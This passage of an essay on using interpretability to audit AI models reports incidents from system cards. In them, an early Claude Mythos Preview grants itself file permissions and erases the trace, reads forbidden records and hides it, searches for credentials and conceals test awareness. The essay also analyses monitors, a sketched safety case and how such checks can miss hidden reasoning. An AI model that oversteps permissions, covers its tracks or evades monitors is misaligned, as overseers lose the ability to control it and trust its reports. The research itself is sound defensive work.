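Anthropic used internal methods more widely on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's 2026 system card, Anthropic listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and found sparse autoencoder features for them. It regularly sampled the model's work during training and flagged samples in which a feature's activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. An AI system sorted the flagged samples and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

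In one flagged sample, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its computer for files that would show how its work would be graded. A person reading the transcript could also have noticed the search, but the features helped reviewers choose which transcripts to read. The monitoring was better suited to finding familiar kinds of misbehavior than new ones, because it started from a list of concepts, supplemented by features that researchers had noticed in other transcripts.

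Internal evidence was more useful for judging whether the model represented its own actions as wrong. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that gave it permission and then erased itself. The model wrote in a code comment that the erasure would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it worked. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The verbalizer's output described the erasure as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

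Even in this case, an attentive reader had reason for suspicion, because the model had used the word "sneaky" for its approach. Activation verbalizers can also invent details, so Anthropic relies on them mainly when the same concept appears repeatedly in their output. The interpretation is more convincing here because the features and the verbalizer agreed.

In another incident, an early version found the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer but gave it a wide margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The model wrote down this reasoning, so the transcript was enough to expose the cover-up. The internal evidence was useful for judging whether the model had found the answer on purpose. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, and features linked to cheating became active only afterward. This suggests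 the discovery was an accident, though a feature Anthropic hadn't identified could have been active earlier.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was fairly confident the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version. Anthropic says in the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, that this model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for its users, and that interpretability indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

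A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, which is hard to detect from transcripts. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos Preview, an activation verbalizer found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary programming work inside the company, the researchers found such signs in only seven, or about 0.3%. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer flags test awareness indiscriminately, although the programming work was also less dramatic than the audits. A probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

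As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to this awareness in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but deception and the pursuit of power changed little.

Other interventions showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Weakening this feature stopped the search, and the model went back to ordinary ways of doing the task. Strengthening it also stopped the search, because the model then recognized the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A developer who weakened such a feature to make a model safer could therefore remove part of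 what makes it refuse.

Anthropic also tried to explain why some kinds of misbehavior became more common later in training. Analyzing the model's internals didn't give a clear answer, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages. In some cases, the researchers made more progress by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehavior. They found examples where training had rewarded very similar actions.

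## Can partial understanding rule out hidden dangerous reasoning?

Auditors can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, such as a set of features that leads it to deceive its users, even if they understand little about the rest of the model. Finding no such mechanism is weaker evidence, because they would get the same result if they had overlooked one. To conclude that a mechanism is absent, they need to know how much of the model they covered and how well their methods detect that kind of mechanism.

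Coverage matters most for hidden dangerous reasoning, which is computation toward a harmful aim that the model's outputs do not reveal. Developers can hope to notice other problems by watching what a model does, but an audit of its internals may be the only way to find this one.

### What a clean audit is worth

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model is dangerous. Let s be the audit's sensitivity, the probability that it finds the danger in a dangerous model. Suppose for simplicity that the audit never raises a false alarm. Clean results then come from safe models, with probability 1 − p, and from dangerous models that the auditors missed, with probability p(1 − s). The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore

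p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Nobody knows the right value of p for a real model, so take an invented one of 10%, as if 100 of every 1,000 models were dangerous. An audit with a sensitivity of 25% catches 25 of them and passes the other 75 along with the 900 safe models. Of the 975 models that pass, 75 are dangerous, or about 7.7%. Better audits do much more:

| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
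|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11% |

A second audit helps only if it catches models the first one missed. Suppose two audits each have a sensitivity of 50%. If their mistakes are independent, 25 of the 100 dangerous models pass both, and the remaining risk is 25 ÷ 925, or 2.7%. If they miss the same models, 50 dangerous models pass both, and the risk is 50 ÷ 950, or 5.3%, the same as after one audit.

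Real audits also raise false alarms, so a positive result doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. An audit that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones will flag 90 of each, so only half of the flagged models are dangerous. Similarly, when a "deception" feature becomes active, auditors can claim to have found a mechanism for deception only after they have tested what the feature does and ruled out innocent explanations.

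The calculation depends on s, which nobody has measured for the problems that matter most, the unknown ones that arise naturally. Auditing games give success rates only for problems that researchers planted, and those rates varied greatly with the method of planting. Developers do discover some natural problems later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations. The sensitivity of the earlier evaluations was therefore below 100%, but the episode doesn't show how far below.

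Lindsey and colleagues say that if they used their method to look for dangerous reasoning, they might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but would be quite likely to miss the computation that mattered. In a formal argument for a model's safety, they say, a search that found nothing would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the possibility that the model is dangerous. Their graphs gave clear insight on a quarter of prompts, but this doesn't measure how often the method would detect danger, since they weren't searching those prompts for it. If the method did detect danger 25% of the time when it was present, finding nothing would lower a 10% risk only to 7.7%, which is consistent with a very modest update.

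### What the tools can miss

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a case in which a model produced something harmful although its attribution graph contained no suspicious idea beforehand. A user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose first letters spelled "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and started to give instructions before it broke off. According to the graph, separate features had each promoted some of the letters, and the model had not combined them into the idea of a bomb before it wrote the word.

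Even after the word "bomb" appeared, the model did not react as it would to a direct request. Lindsey and colleagues found two features related to harmful requests or refusals that were active at that point, but only at about 30% and 10% of their level for a direct request. They were weak because other features had stayed inactive, which the graph could not show, since it includes only active features. The researchers guessed that the model had not connected the bomb with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a feature for making a bomb at that word, the harmful-request features became more active and the model could refuse immediately.

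The model had no hidden aim in this example. Still, an auditor who looked for a harmful concept before the model began its answer would have found none, and an alarm tuned to direct requests might not have gone off.

Dangerous computation could also lie in the part of a model that the tools fail to reconstruct, as with the scrambled request for malicious software. Rare concepts are especially likely to end up there.

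Improving the tools where they already work does little about this. Suppose that 80 of the 100 dangerous models have problems the tools can detect, and that auditors catch 95% of these models. The other 20 have problems the tools cannot detect. Then 4 models with detectable problems and 20 with undetectable ones pass the audit, and the remaining risk is 24 ÷ 924, or 2.6%. Catching every detectable problem would lower the risk only to 20 ÷ 920, or 2.2%.

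### A safety case built on features

Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic has published a sketch of a safety case, based on interpretability, for a future model that may be capable of sabotage and of hiding its abilities in tests. All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary, and the aim was to work out what researchers would have to show.

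The imagined developers train sparse autoencoders on every layer. They list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret plans, and search for features that match. Some are of moderate concern, such as deception in general, which is often harmless. Others are of high concern, such as the intention to carry out a harmful plan. When people use the model, a program monitors the high-concern features and ends the session if one activates. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model.

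Anthropic's argument relies on the claim that the model cannot reason dangerously without activating at least one feature on the developers' list. Anthropic does not make the stronger claim that features are the true units of the model's computation, so its argument is less vulnerable to disputes over what a feature is. But the claim still covers everything the model might do, including reasoning that nobody thought to look for. The developers' list begins with human concepts, so it would not include an aim for which people have no concept.

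The researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill also pointed out that an autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of the text it sees, while a feature of high concern should almost never be active in normal use. To find such a feature, researchers would have to make the model behave badly, show it records of harmful behavior, or look for a related feature in harmless situations. For example, a feature that is active when a model plays a lying car salesman might also be active when it assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this kind of transfer likely, but would find it difficult to be highly confident. A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem.

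Monitoring a feature for harmful plans can also cause false alarms. Anthropic expects that such a feature would be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The reply to Goldowsky-Dill suggested combining features, for example by raising an alarm if the model represents a harmful plan and does not attribute it to a fictional character. This rule would remove many false alarms, but it would miss a model that represents its own plan as part of a story.

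The sketch tries to measure coverage by comparing two numbers: how many examples an attacker would have to slip into the training text to give a model a hidden trigger for bad behavior, and how many examples an autoencoder needs to learn a new feature. Suppose the attacker needs 1,000 and the autoencoder needs 100. An autoencoder trained on a random tenth of the text would see about 100 of the attacker's examples, so developers who used comfortably more than a tenth could expect it to learn the feature. Anthropic assumes that problems that arise by themselves take more examples than deliberate ones. If so, the same autoencoder would cover them too. Anthropic also warns that the real numbers might make the method impractical. The method seems to offer little protection against an aim that a model acquires later, when developers train it by rewarding its behavior.

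The developers in the sketch also test their whole method on three models with planted problems, and the features of concern are active every time one of these models misbehaves. This would be encouraging but would not establish a high sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of catching n models out of n is sⁿ. For three models, this chance is still 5% when s is 0.37:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

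Three successes out of three are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity of only 37%. At that sensitivity, an initial 10% risk would still be more than 6% after a test that found nothing. To support a sensitivity of 90%, the developers would have to catch the planted problems in about 30 models in a row. They would also need reason to believe that planted problems resemble natural ones, an assumption Anthropic lists among the sketch's weaknesses.

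Training a model on an interpretability tool's readings may change what the tool can detect without removing the danger, so the sketch forbids such training.

Anthropic concludes that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage. The interpretability sketch is useful mainly because it replaces a vague hope with claims that researchers can test separately.

### Checking every feature

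Elhage and colleagues proposed the more ambitious goal of making the list of features complete. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains how this might support claims such as "a model will never lie". Developers normally measure a machine learning system's average performance on inputs like the ones it was trained on, but a claim that it will never lie concerns the worst case on any input, including inputs unlike anything in the tests. With a complete list, researchers might check whether any feature could be part of a deliberate lie, instead of trying every input.

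Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and it depends on researchers first solving superposition and learning to analyze very large models. He has some reasons to hope that the size of the task is manageable. Features often form families, such as detectors for the same word in different languages. People can understand a database with millions of entries because it is ordered, and they might be able to understand a model's features for the same reason.

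He also prefers working up from small parts to searching directly for a dangerous concept, because someone who starts with a plausible assumption can easily find evidence for it even if it is wrong. In an image network, for example, a probe may seem to find a "dog head detector" in a layer that does not have one yet, because the layer already detects snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. An auditor who expects a deception feature could make the same mistake.

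But a complete list of features might not be enough, because danger can come from how features combine. Features for a password, for sending a message and for a particular person are each harmless, but a plan to send that person the password uses all three. Anthropic concedes that whether a feature is worrying may depend on the circuit it takes part in. A model with a billion features has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and a plan may involve many more than two features. Researchers could skip the pairs with no strong connection, but they would then need to understand the connections as well as the features.

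Researchers would also have to know that the list of features was complete. Reconstructing every activation on a large body of text would not prove this, because the list would still lack any feature that was never active on that text. Autoencoders have also reconstructed artificial activations fairly well from the wrong features, so good reconstruction may not even show that the listed features are the right ones. In principle, Olah's proposal would let researchers show that dangerous reasoning is absent as well as present, but they have no test yet for whether they have carried it out.

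Olah accepts that AI systems may have to do much of this work, but worries that interpretability would then tend to fail in the same cases as other safety methods that rely on AI. In terms of the two audits above, this overlap would raise the remaining risk from 2.7% toward 5.3%.

### Sparse circuits and full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in December 2025 that full understanding of neural networks is still worth seeking. He compared current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas with a debugger, a programmer can inspect the program's whole state and often find several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail, which matters because future systems may be very different from current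 ones.

Gao supports the argument with his team's own results. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train networks that are easier to understand from the start. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few dozen connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task.

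One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The remaining circuit works in four steps:

1. It records single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
2. Two neurons turn this into one signal for "there is a quotation mark" and another for which kind it is.
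3. An attention step looks back past the words in between, finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the current position.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. Gao compares such circuits with a well-known one from 2022 that other researchers found in an ordinary model. That circuit left out the MLP layers and involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The sparse models perform behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

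This is the closest anyone has come to a complete account of a behavior in a language model, but the researchers had chosen the behavior. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they replaced everything outside it with average values. This shows that the task doesn't need the other parts, but not what those parts do when they are present. A dangerous mechanism elsewhere in the model could interfere on some unusual input without affecting the test result. OpenAI says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted, and that its explanations of more complicated behaviors are only partial.

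For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to be zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger sparse models did better on both measures, but they are inefficient to train and run, so no company is likely to build its leading product this way. OpenAI suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing models instead. Gao hopes that researchers could fully understand a model like GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, and use what they learned to understand a model like GPT-2. But he says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding his field can think of.

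A commenter on Gao's argument doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question about the model would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it made the answer wrong. Gao might accept strong evidence instead of proof, but the commenter thought that self-repair made even this hard, and that such a modest goal should no longer be called "ambitious".

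I find no reason in this objection to stop the research, and the commenter did not want that either. → 

### Combining methods that are not reliable

Nanda came to doubt the hope for certainty in May 2025.
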